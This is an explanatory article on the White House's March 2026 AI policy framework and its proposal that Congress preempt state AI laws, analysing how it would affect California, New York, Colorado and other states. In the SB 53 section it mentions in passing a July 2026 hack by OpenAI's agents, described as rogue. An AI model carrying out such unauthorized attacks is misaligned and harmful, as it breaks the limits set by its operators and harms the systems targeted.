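# The White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 2026

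## What the framework is and where it came from

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* is a four-page list of recommendations for a federal law on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on March 20, 2026. The White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws with one national standard. The framework also includes proposals on child safety, electricity prices, copyright, censorship, innovation and job training.

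The document carries no byline. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) credits it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, or "AI czar" in most press reports. The attribution seems reliable because President Trump had assigned the job to the holders of those two posts in an executive order of December 11, 2025 (the December order).

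The framework is not legally binding. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that it is neither a regulation nor an executive order, and that it gives federal agencies no instructions. A president can propose a law and lobby for it, but Congress must turn each recommendation into a bill and pass it in both chambers before he can sign it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Republicans would need some Democratic votes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework lacks detail on how to turn its proposals into legislation. For example, the text does not define "AI" and sets no penalties.

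### Seven sections and 27 recommendations

| Section | Title | Main subjects | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Protecting Children and Empowering Parents | Parental controls, age checks, self-harm and exploitation | 7 |
| II | Safeguarding and Strengthening American Communities | Electricity bills, permits for power plants, scams, national security, small business | 5 |
| III | Respecting Intellectual Property Rights and Supporting Creators | Copyright, licensing, AI imitations of real people | 4 |
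| IV | Preventing Censorship and Protecting Free Speech | Government pressure on AI companies | 2 |
| V | Enabling Innovation and Ensuring American AI Dominance | Supervised testing programs, federal data, no new regulator | 3 |
| VI | Educating Americans and Developing an AI-Ready Workforce | Training, labor market research, land-grant institutions | 3 |
| VII | Establishing a Federal Policy Framework, Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws | Which state laws should fall and which should stand | 3, with 6 sub-points |

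Early coverage gave other totals. Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, a report for the Associated Press, wrote of a half-dozen guiding principles. That number probably comes from the White House's press announcement of the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), which lists six "key objectives" and leaves state law to a separate closing passage. The six objectives match the framework's first six sections, and state law is the seventh. Sacks used a shorter list, the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Davis Wright Tremaine counted "more than two dozen" recommendations, and Digital Health Insights counted 27, the number of top-level bullets in the text. The text also has six sub-points, all in section VII. Three name state laws that Congress should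 leave alone, and three name things that states should not do.

The framework's 27 items vary greatly in weight. One is only the first half of a sentence, which its sub-points complete. In at least five, the White House asks Congress not to do something, such as create a new AI regulator or interfere in the copyright cases now before the courts. It asks Congress only to "consider" acting on licensing for creators and on AI imitations of real people.

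The sections are not ordered by their importance to the administration. State law comes last, yet CSET identifies overriding state regulation as the underlying goal of the whole document, and the White House said in its announcement that the framework can succeed only if it applies uniformly across the country. Child safety comes first, although it had not previously been a core part of the administration's AI strategy. CSET offers two explanations, which could both be true. Officials may have recognized how much the issue now matters to both parties, or they may have hoped that opening with popular proposals would soften the reception of the unpopular one on state law. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Kim and O'Brien that the text read like an attempt "to build a larger tent".

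### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Section VII proposes preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. Where it has not, courts may still find a conflict. The Supreme Court has found one where a company could not comply with both sets of rules, and where a state law frustrated Congress's intent to create a uniform national system, according to *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023).

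How much power states lose to federal preemption depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but a worker covered by both a state and a federal minimum gets the higher of the two, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage* page. A state can therefore require $15. If Congress instead made $7.25 the most a state could require, employers could still choose to pay more, but a worker in that state would lose the legal right to the other $7.75.

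Much federal law works as a floor. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones in force. In section VII, the White House asks mostly for a ceiling, with carve-outs for categories of state law that would survive. Someone who supports "a federal AI law" may therefore still oppose the framework, because they want states to be free to add to national rules.

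A moratorium goes further than a ceiling because it can block state rules without putting a federal rule in their place, as if Congress abolished every state minimum wage and set none of its own. Republican leaders tried a moratorium first.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

States had been legislating on AI while Congress did not. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. Digital Health Insights reported more than 700, and said at least 18 states enacted substantive AI laws. The two counts presumably define an AI bill differently. Technology companies and the White House called the state laws a patchwork that would slow American firms.

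In the first half of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led an effort to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium was to be part of the budget reconciliation bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, so the moratorium would have needed no Democratic votes. The procedure is only for provisions that affect the budget, which helps explain why the Senate version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving money from a $42 billion federal program for broadband access.

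Opponents of the provision in both parties included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic side. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of votes, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed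 99-1 at the start of July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

That tally makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. If Tillis was the only "no", then Cruz voted to delete the measure he had championed, most likely because he had already lost. Cantwell said that removing it would let Congress work on a national framework that still protected consumers. The vote does show that almost no one would still publicly defend a ban on state rules with no federal protections to replace them.

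The White House kept pursuing the idea. Its AI Action Plan, a strategy paper published later in July, proposed withholding broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump backed him on social media the next day, writing that the country needed "one Federal Standard" and that Congress should put it in the defence bill "or pass a separate Bill". Critics replied that the measure had nothing to do with defence, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a poison pill.

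This second attempt never reached a vote. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for such a provision, though he was still looking for others. Several Republican lawmakers and governors had joined the Democrats in opposing the provision. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) observed that it was never clear what its text would have been.

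### The December order and its section 8

Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Kim and O'Brien describe it as an order to block states from writing their own regulations. That may have been the aim, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and Trump acknowledged in the opening section that his administration would have to "act with the Congress" to get a national standard. In the meantime, he told federal agencies to oppose state AI laws by other means, including lawsuits and conditions on federal grants.

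The framework comes from section 8 of the order. In it, Trump told Sacks, his advisor on AI and crypto, and Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, to jointly prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework. The framework was to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, which section 2 defines as sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Other sections gave officials 30 or 90 days for their tasks, but section 8 set no deadline. The framework came out 99 days after the order.

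Trump also barred the two men from recommending preemption of otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A fourth exemption covered "other topics as shall be determined", without specifying who would determine them.

These limits are weaker than they look. They applied to two officials, Sacks and Kratsios, and not to Congress, which can still preempt state child-safety laws. No state could have sued to enforce them, because under section 9 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The limits also cover only "otherwise lawful" state laws, which excludes any that the administration considers unconstitutional.

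The framework keeps the order's three named exemptions and adds one for state enforcement of general fraud and consumer protection laws. Its wording on children is narrower, however. The order exempts state AI laws on "child safety protections", while the framework refers to "generally applicable" laws protecting children, which may not include a state law written only for AI chatbots.

The order also covered most of the framework's other topics. Trump wrote in it that a national standard should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities, which are four of Sacks's five Cs under slightly different names. These goals probably go back to July, when Blackburn moved to kill the moratorium and said it did too little for "kids, creators, and conservatives". The framework has a section for each of those groups, and seems to be partly an answer to her. The section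 on workers was added later. White House officials told Fox News that the framework carried out the order "while also expanding workforce and education opportunities".

### The timetable

On the eve of the release, Kratsios told Fox News that he wanted a law "this year" and "as fast as we can". The White House was a little less specific in its announcement, referring to work with Congress "in the coming months". Kratsios thought the proposals could win support from both parties. He and Sacks had spent the previous few weeks meeting lawmakers, including the leaders of the Republican majorities in the House and Senate, whom he expected to be "excited".

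Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) lists Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and the chairs of three House committees among those who approved of the framework on the first day. But House Republicans were not the ones who had blocked the moratorium in July 2025. Unlike the moratorium, the framework could not go through reconciliation, so it needed Democratic votes in the Senate, in a year when the whole House and a third of the Senate faced election. It also needed the support of Republicans like Blackburn, who had released a rival draft two days before the framework came out.

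Sacks left his post six days after the release. Bose reported for Reuters that he had reached the limit for a special government employee, who may work 130 days in any 12-month period. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, notes that the days he worked were not consecutive, which is how an appointment from December 2024 lasted into March 2026. There is no sign of a quarrel over the framework. Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and said he would keep promoting the proposals from there. But the council only gives advice, so one of the framework's two authors had given up his White House post just as negotiations with Congress were due to begin.

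By autumn, Congress seemed set to miss the timetable. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on September 28 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Democrats then won control of the Congress that begins in January 2027, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they planned legislation on AI systems and data centers. On November 20, with about six weeks left in Kratsios's timetable, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails for AI in the next Congress.

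## Which state laws Congress is asked to override

The framework has not overridden any state AI law. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies in the week of the release that state laws remain in operation "unless and until Congress acts", and Congress has not acted. Two of the laws most at risk, in New York and Colorado, take effect on January 1, 2027. Whether a federal statute modelled on the framework would override them depends on section VII, which is less than a page long and does not define its main terms.

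### The text of section VII

In Section VII, the White House first asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so that companies face one "minimally burdensome national standard" and "not fifty discordant ones". It does not explain when a burden is undue. Congress could count only the cost to companies, or it could weigh that cost against the harm a law prevents. A rule that costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents one serious accident might be an undue burden by the first method but not by the second.

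The White House then adds two wider grounds for preemption. States should not govern areas "better suited to the Federal Government" or act contrary to the national strategy for "global AI dominance". Three specific prohibitions follow:

- States may not regulate AI development. The White House's reason is that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.
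- States may not "unduly burden" Americans' use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it.
- States may not penalize AI developers when a third party breaks the law using their models.

There are also three carve-outs:

- States keep their "traditional police powers" (their general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare) to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users. The White House includes here "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".
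- States keep their zoning laws and their authority over where AI infrastructure goes.
- States keep control of their own use of AI, both in what they buy and in services such as policing and public education.

Because only the second prohibition contains the word "unduly", the other two would cover even sensible state rules that cost companies little, such as a rule on how they train models. The White House also doesn't explain which applies when a law fits both a prohibition and a carve-out. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of product liability law, a traditional part of consumer protection, which the first carve-out seems to preserve and the third prohibition seems to restrict.

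Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, takes "AI development" to mean creating models, as opposed to deploying or using them. The line is not always clear. Suppose a software company buys a general-purpose model, adapts it to screen job applicants and sells the result. The company that trained the original model would call the software company a customer, but under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, the software company is a developer.

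The prohibition on unduly burdening lawful uses of AI could reach much further, because people can do most of what they do with AI without it. Kraus compares it to the "right to compute" bills that have advanced in several state legislatures, one of which became law in Montana. The law firm Goodwin, in *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), reads the clause as an attempt to stop states from imposing "any AI-specific requirements on deployed applications". That reading seems too strong, since it ignores the word "unduly". Davis Wright Tremaine is less certain, and asks whether the clause would reach California's requirement that a business tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. That requirement is hard to call an undue burden, since a one-line notice would satisfy it.

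Kratsios seems to want the principle read broadly. Kraus describes an interview in which Kratsios suggested that it would also cover state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning particular lines of business. He was responding to a New York bill that would make chatbot operators liable when their products practice certain professions without a license, such as by giving legal advice.

The carve-out for a state's own use of AI is the clearest of the three and a real concession. According to Kraus, a near-final draft of the 2025 reconciliation bill would have spared state procurement rules only if they streamlined procedures in a way that helped AI adoption. The framework has no such condition, so under the carve-out a state could bar its police from using facial recognition or keep chatbots out of its public schools.

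### The meaning of "general applicability"

A law of general applicability binds everyone in a field and does not single out AI. The standard example is a fraud statute, which applies equally to a swindler who clones a voice with AI and one who forges a signature by hand. A statute that applies only to AI-generated voices is not general in this sense, even if it is meant to prevent the same fraud.

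Kraus points out that "generally applicable" is a legal term of art, at least in some contexts, so the first carve-out may be narrower than it appears. On this reading, states could still enforce general laws that happen to cover AI, but their AI-specific laws on children or consumers would be open to preemption. The framework's section on children supports this reading. It also refers to "generally applicable laws protecting children", and its example is a general law that covers AI incidentally, the prohibition of child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI".

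Davis Wright Tremaine reads the carve-out more broadly. The firm lists the protected laws as those that "protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers", without the qualifier, and thinks the administration considers child protection an appropriate area for states to regulate AI. It also calls the proposed preemption modest compared with the administration's earlier positions. The word "particular" supports the broader reading, since "particular laws to protect children" seems to refer to specific statutes.

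Another argument for the broad reading is that the general test in section VII applies only to "state AI laws". If the carve-out protects only laws that are not about AI, it mostly protects laws that the test never threatened, and lawyers usually avoid a reading that makes words redundant. This argument is good but not decisive. The three prohibitions come under a bullet about "State laws" in general, so even a narrow carve-out would have some effect there. Drafters also often list exemptions that aren't needed, to reassure people.

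Even the narrow reading leaves some cases unclear. Goodwin asks whether merely mentioning AI makes a law AI-specific. If a state adds the words "including by means of artificial intelligence" to its fraud statute, the law barely changes, because it already covered such fraud. But a strict test based on wording would move the statute from the protected group to the exposed one. It would also give legislators a reason to describe AI without naming it. Colorado's new law, for instance, regulates "automated decision-making technology" and defines that term without the words "artificial intelligence".

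The ambiguity matters most for children, because section 8 of the December order exempted state AI laws on child safety from the recommendation. On the narrow reading, the framework protects child-safety laws that apply generally, but not those that apply only to AI. A state law requiring chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, for example, would be exempt under the order but not under the framework. Kraus concludes that the narrow reading would "somewhat conflict" with the order.

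"Somewhat" is probably right, because a law outside the carve-outs would be preempted only if it also imposed an undue burden or violated one of the prohibitions, and a crisis-line rule may do neither. But the order would have settled the matter in the state's favor, while under the framework the state would have to argue that any burden is not undue.

### Five kinds of state law put to the test

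The table below applies section VII to some real laws and one common proposal. The results are predictions, because the federal statute does not exist yet. On the broad reading, the carve-outs preserve any state law meant to protect children or consumers, even one written for AI, and the prohibitions cover only what their wording requires. On the narrow reading, the carve-outs preserve only laws that do not single out AI, and the prohibitions cover most AI-specific duties.

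| State law | Status in early December 2026 | Broad reading of the carve-outs | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety-plan duties fall, incident reporting survives | Almost all of it falls |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Safety-plan duties fall, incident reporting survives | Almost all of it falls |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Survives | Could fall |
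| Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy | Enacted by April 2026 | Survive | Fall |
| A state data-center moratorium | Under consideration in several states in April 2026 | Survives | Uncertain |

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must publish safety plans and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, summarizes the law's "catastrophic risks" as incidents that injure 50 or more people or do $1 billion in damage. Most of the law has been in force since January, and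 penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 conflicts directly with the proposed ban on state regulation of AI development. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as a law that "centers on the development stage". Kraus considers the law's safety-plan provisions a likelier target than its duty to report incidents. The plans cover matters such as cybersecurity and built-in safeguards, which companies deal with while they are building a model. The reporting duty also covers models already in use, so it might survive if the White House cares mainly about development.

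California could also argue that SB 53 only makes each company publish and follow a plan it writes itself, but this argument probably fails because a legal duty to follow a plan for building models is still a rule about how companies build them. The first carve-out would not help much either, even on a broad reading. SB 53 is far from generally applicable, since it covers only a handful of very large AI companies, and it deals more with catastrophe than with fraud or consumer protection. The part of the law that sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster, should survive on any reading because it is closer to a state's own use of AI than to regulation.

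SB 53 is a modest law, which Newsom signed after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers that a mistake. California has since adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The same prohibition could apply to audits of how a company builds its models.

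Federal preemption would mostly affect New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, the same way it affects SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, a week after the framework came out. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the changes bring it closer to California's law. Legislators replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

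New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks governing development (Davis Polk, 2026), and preemption would affect those duties in the same way as California's. New York's own additions include a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power makes it harder to describe the act as only a disclosure law. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. On the broad reading, that duty survives for models in use, as in California.

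New York is preparing as if no federal law were coming. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers could begin registering in the second week of November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week later.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

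Colorado's AI law was the only state law Trump specifically criticized in the December order. He wrote that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results. The law, passed in 2024, never took effect. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, by votes of 57-6 in the House and 34-1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators dropped two of the old law's main requirements, a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments.

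The law's remaining requirements mostly concern notice and appeal. They cover software that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. For example, a landlord who uses a scoring tool to choose tenants must tell applicants about it beforehand, and a public notice is enough. The landlord must give anyone rejected a plain-language account of the tool's role within 30 days. The rejected applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The company that made the tool must give the landlord documents on the tool's intended uses and known limits. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first.

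SB 26-189 survives on the broad reading. Legislators placed it in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and made each violation a deceptive trade practice, so it looks like one of the "particular laws" that "protect consumers". Its place in the statute book matters little on the narrow reading. The law requires a landlord who uses software to turn down a tenant to explain the decision, but not a landlord who does so on a hunch. Because landlords may lawfully choose tenants without AI, the prohibition on burdening lawful uses seems to apply.

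The answer then depends on what "unduly" means. The case against Colorado is weaker now than it was in March, because the new law, SB 26-189, drops the old law's impact assessments and risk management programs, which Kraus suggested the White House may have had in mind. The new law also spares lenders from sending a second notice when the one they already send under federal credit law covers the same information. If Congress preempted the new law anyway, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act would remain, since it applies to landlords whether or not they use software. SB 26-189 leaves that older act in force and also lets plaintiffs use it against tool makers, but only for uses that the maker intended or marketed.

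The January 1 start date for Colorado's law seems firm but not certain. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January 1 date on November 20.

### AI therapy and data-center moratoriums

Illinois and Nevada have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots, Kraus reports. Whether the prohibition on burdening lawful uses would override these bans depends on whether a chatbot is compared with an unlicensed person or a licensed therapist. An unlicensed person who offers therapy breaks the law, so by that comparison a chatbot's therapy is not "lawful if performed without AI", and the states may forbid it. A licensed therapist may lawfully offer therapy, so by that comparison they may not. Neither state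 gives chatbots a way to get a license, so even one that outperformed most therapists would remain illegal.

The first comparison seems more natural, since both states are applying an old licensing rule to a new kind of practitioner. On the broad reading, these laws also protect consumers, so they would stay in force. But Kratsios's remark about "banning particular verticals" suggests that the administration prefers the second comparison. On the narrow reading, the laws single out AI and bar it from a whole line of work, so they would be overridden.

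Whether a state moratorium on data centers would survive preemption depends on the zoning carve-out. In April Kraus reported that several states were considering a temporary halt to new data centers and that some local governments had already imposed one. States also enacted dozens of laws regulating data centers in 2025. On the broad reading, the carve-out protects a two-year statewide ban on new sites because the ban is a decision about placement. A moratorium on all data centers may also not be an "AI law", since many data centers store files or run ordinary websites.

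On the narrow reading, the power to "determine the placement" of a data center lets a state decide where it goes, but not whether it may be built. Kraus adds that the White House might treat other data-center laws as regulation of AI development. The December order would have given states a stronger case, because its exemption covered data-center infrastructure in general. The framework mentions only zoning and placement, so a state limit on how much water an AI data center may use would fit the order's exemption better than the framework's.

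### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains an AI model once and sells it everywhere. It cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so if California requires a safeguard during training, Texans get it too. The strictest large state then sets the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. Trump made a version of this complaint in the December order, writing that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the White House's point that AI development is interstate "certainly fair enough".

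He also complained about a patchwork of 50 different regimes, which he said was hardest on start-ups. The two complaints don't fit together perfectly. If every developer follows the strictest state's law, the country has one rule in practice, and the objection is to who wrote it. A patchwork in the ordinary sense arises when companies can treat customers differently in each state, which is more true of businesses that use AI than of those that build it.

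Colorado and California, for example, both have rules on automated decisions that start on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan sets out how they differ. If a large employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and a trained recruiter studies each ranking alongside other information and can overrule it, California's rules do not apply, because they cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment. Colorado's law does apply if the ranking affects the outcome, because it covers tools that "guide" or "assist" a decision. If the employer removes the recruiter, both states' rules apply, but California requires a much fuller explanation before the employer uses the tool, while Colorado leaves most of the detail until after a rejection. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado exempts none for its size and also covers nonprofits and insurance decisions.

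Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, told Colorado's attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily" from similar federal and state frameworks. The Chamber also asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, because the state would otherwise publish the rules shortly before they took effect.

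The White House would ban state laws on frontier models outright, but these laws are much less of a patchwork. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's SB 53, which Newsom had called a blueprint for other states. MultiState suggested in 2025 that aligning the two laws could strengthen both against federal preemption. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, which starts in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three under the same headings of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The argument that state laws burden start-ups is also weak here, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That argument is stronger against Colorado's law, which can cover a ten-person company.

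State laws could diverge again. California has added audit standards, and New York's new office can write rules that no other state has. A national statute would have the advantage of preventing that, but Congress could get much of this benefit by adopting the three states' common requirements as federal law.

### What would replace the state laws

Opponents of the framework object mainly to what it leaves out. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the White House calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but does not say what that standard should be. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, called the framework a "half-measure". In his view, overriding state laws makes sense only if Congress puts a comprehensive federal standard in their place.

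The White House proposes federal duties to protect children, such as age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but almost nothing that would bind developers of frontier models. It asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies understand these models and plan for their risks, partly by consulting the developers, and it opposes creating any new body to write rules. If Congress enacted exactly that and preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no US law would replace their requirement that the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it. The framework also has no substitute for Colorado's notices and appeals.

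Some Republicans also object to preemption. On March 3, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a letter urging the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws, according to Cooper and colleagues. The lawmakers called state-led efforts "fully consistent with conservative principles". Goodwin notes that Montana, Texas and Utah had already enacted significant AI legislation, so the dispute also involves Republican-led states.

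The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supports a federal standard but disagrees with the White House about which state laws it should override. It wants Congress to separate protections, "such as child safety and transparency", from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53 and the RAISE Act arguably count as protections because they are largely transparency laws, and so does much of what remains of Colorado's law. The White House's proposed ban on state regulation of AI development makes no exception for transparency.

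## Federal action against state AI laws without Congress

Only Congress can enact section VII, but Trump did not want to leave state laws alone while it decided. Sections 3 to 7 of his December 2025 order created five tools for use "until such a national standard exists". By early December 2026, the Justice Department had gone to court in two cases and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a policy statement. Neither case had produced a ruling on whether a state AI law is valid.

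An executive order cannot itself preempt a state law, so each tool depends on some other legal authority. The government can answer that Trump never claimed it could, since he declared no state law void and told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

| Section | Tool | Legal theory | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | The laws violate the Constitution or conflict with federal regulations | January 10, 2026 |
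| 4 | A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | No force of its own; it picks targets for the other tools | March 11, 2026 |
| 5 | Limits on broadband money and other grants | The federal government may attach conditions to its money | March 11, 2026 for broadband; none for other grants |
| 6 | A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | A federal regulation can displace state rules | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
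| 7 | An FTC statement on "truthful outputs" | The federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require deception | March 11, 2026 |

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, a day before the deadline, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The attorney general or a designee chairs it, and its members come from offices including the Solicitor General's and the Civil Division. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy of American AI dominance. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate group, which the department formed in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

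A judge cannot strike down a state law just because it conflicts with White House policy, so the order suggests legal grounds. The first is that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

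The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The justices held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The government could argue that a developer cannot easily train a separate model for California the way a farmer can keep separate pens. That argument is stronger against a law that dictates how a model behaves than against a transparency law like SB 53.

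The second ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. This seems weak for now, because there are few federal regulations on AI for a state law to conflict with. The third covers any law that is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment.

### The Colorado case

The Justice Department relied on the catch-all when it first went to court. On April 9, xAI sued to block Colorado's original AI law, SB 24-205, with six claims under the First Amendment, the commerce clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. The department moved to join the suit on April 24. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reported that the department had never intervened in a challenge to state AI rules before. Its press release (Justice Department, 2026) quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and does not mention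 the task force.

The department's claim concerned equal protection. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the judge let the government join the case the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to intervene in equal protection suits that the attorney general certifies as important.

SB 24-205 required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in outcomes between groups. For example, a lender's software might approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, although nobody designed it to consider race. The government argued that fear of liability would push such a lender to adjust the software by race until the gap closed, and that the state would therefore be coercing the lender to discriminate. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination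 meant to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination".

One reply to the first argument is that federal employment law has restricted practices with an unjustified disparate impact for decades, and that a company can often reduce a gap without considering anyone's race, for example by dropping a criterion that does not predict repayment. The exemption was harder for Colorado to defend, because it openly treated some discrimination as acceptable under the statute.

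No judge has decided between these arguments. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause the case, and the parties pointed to the possibility that legislators would soon replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved the pause on these terms:

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules to implement the law.
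- Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- The pause also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session.

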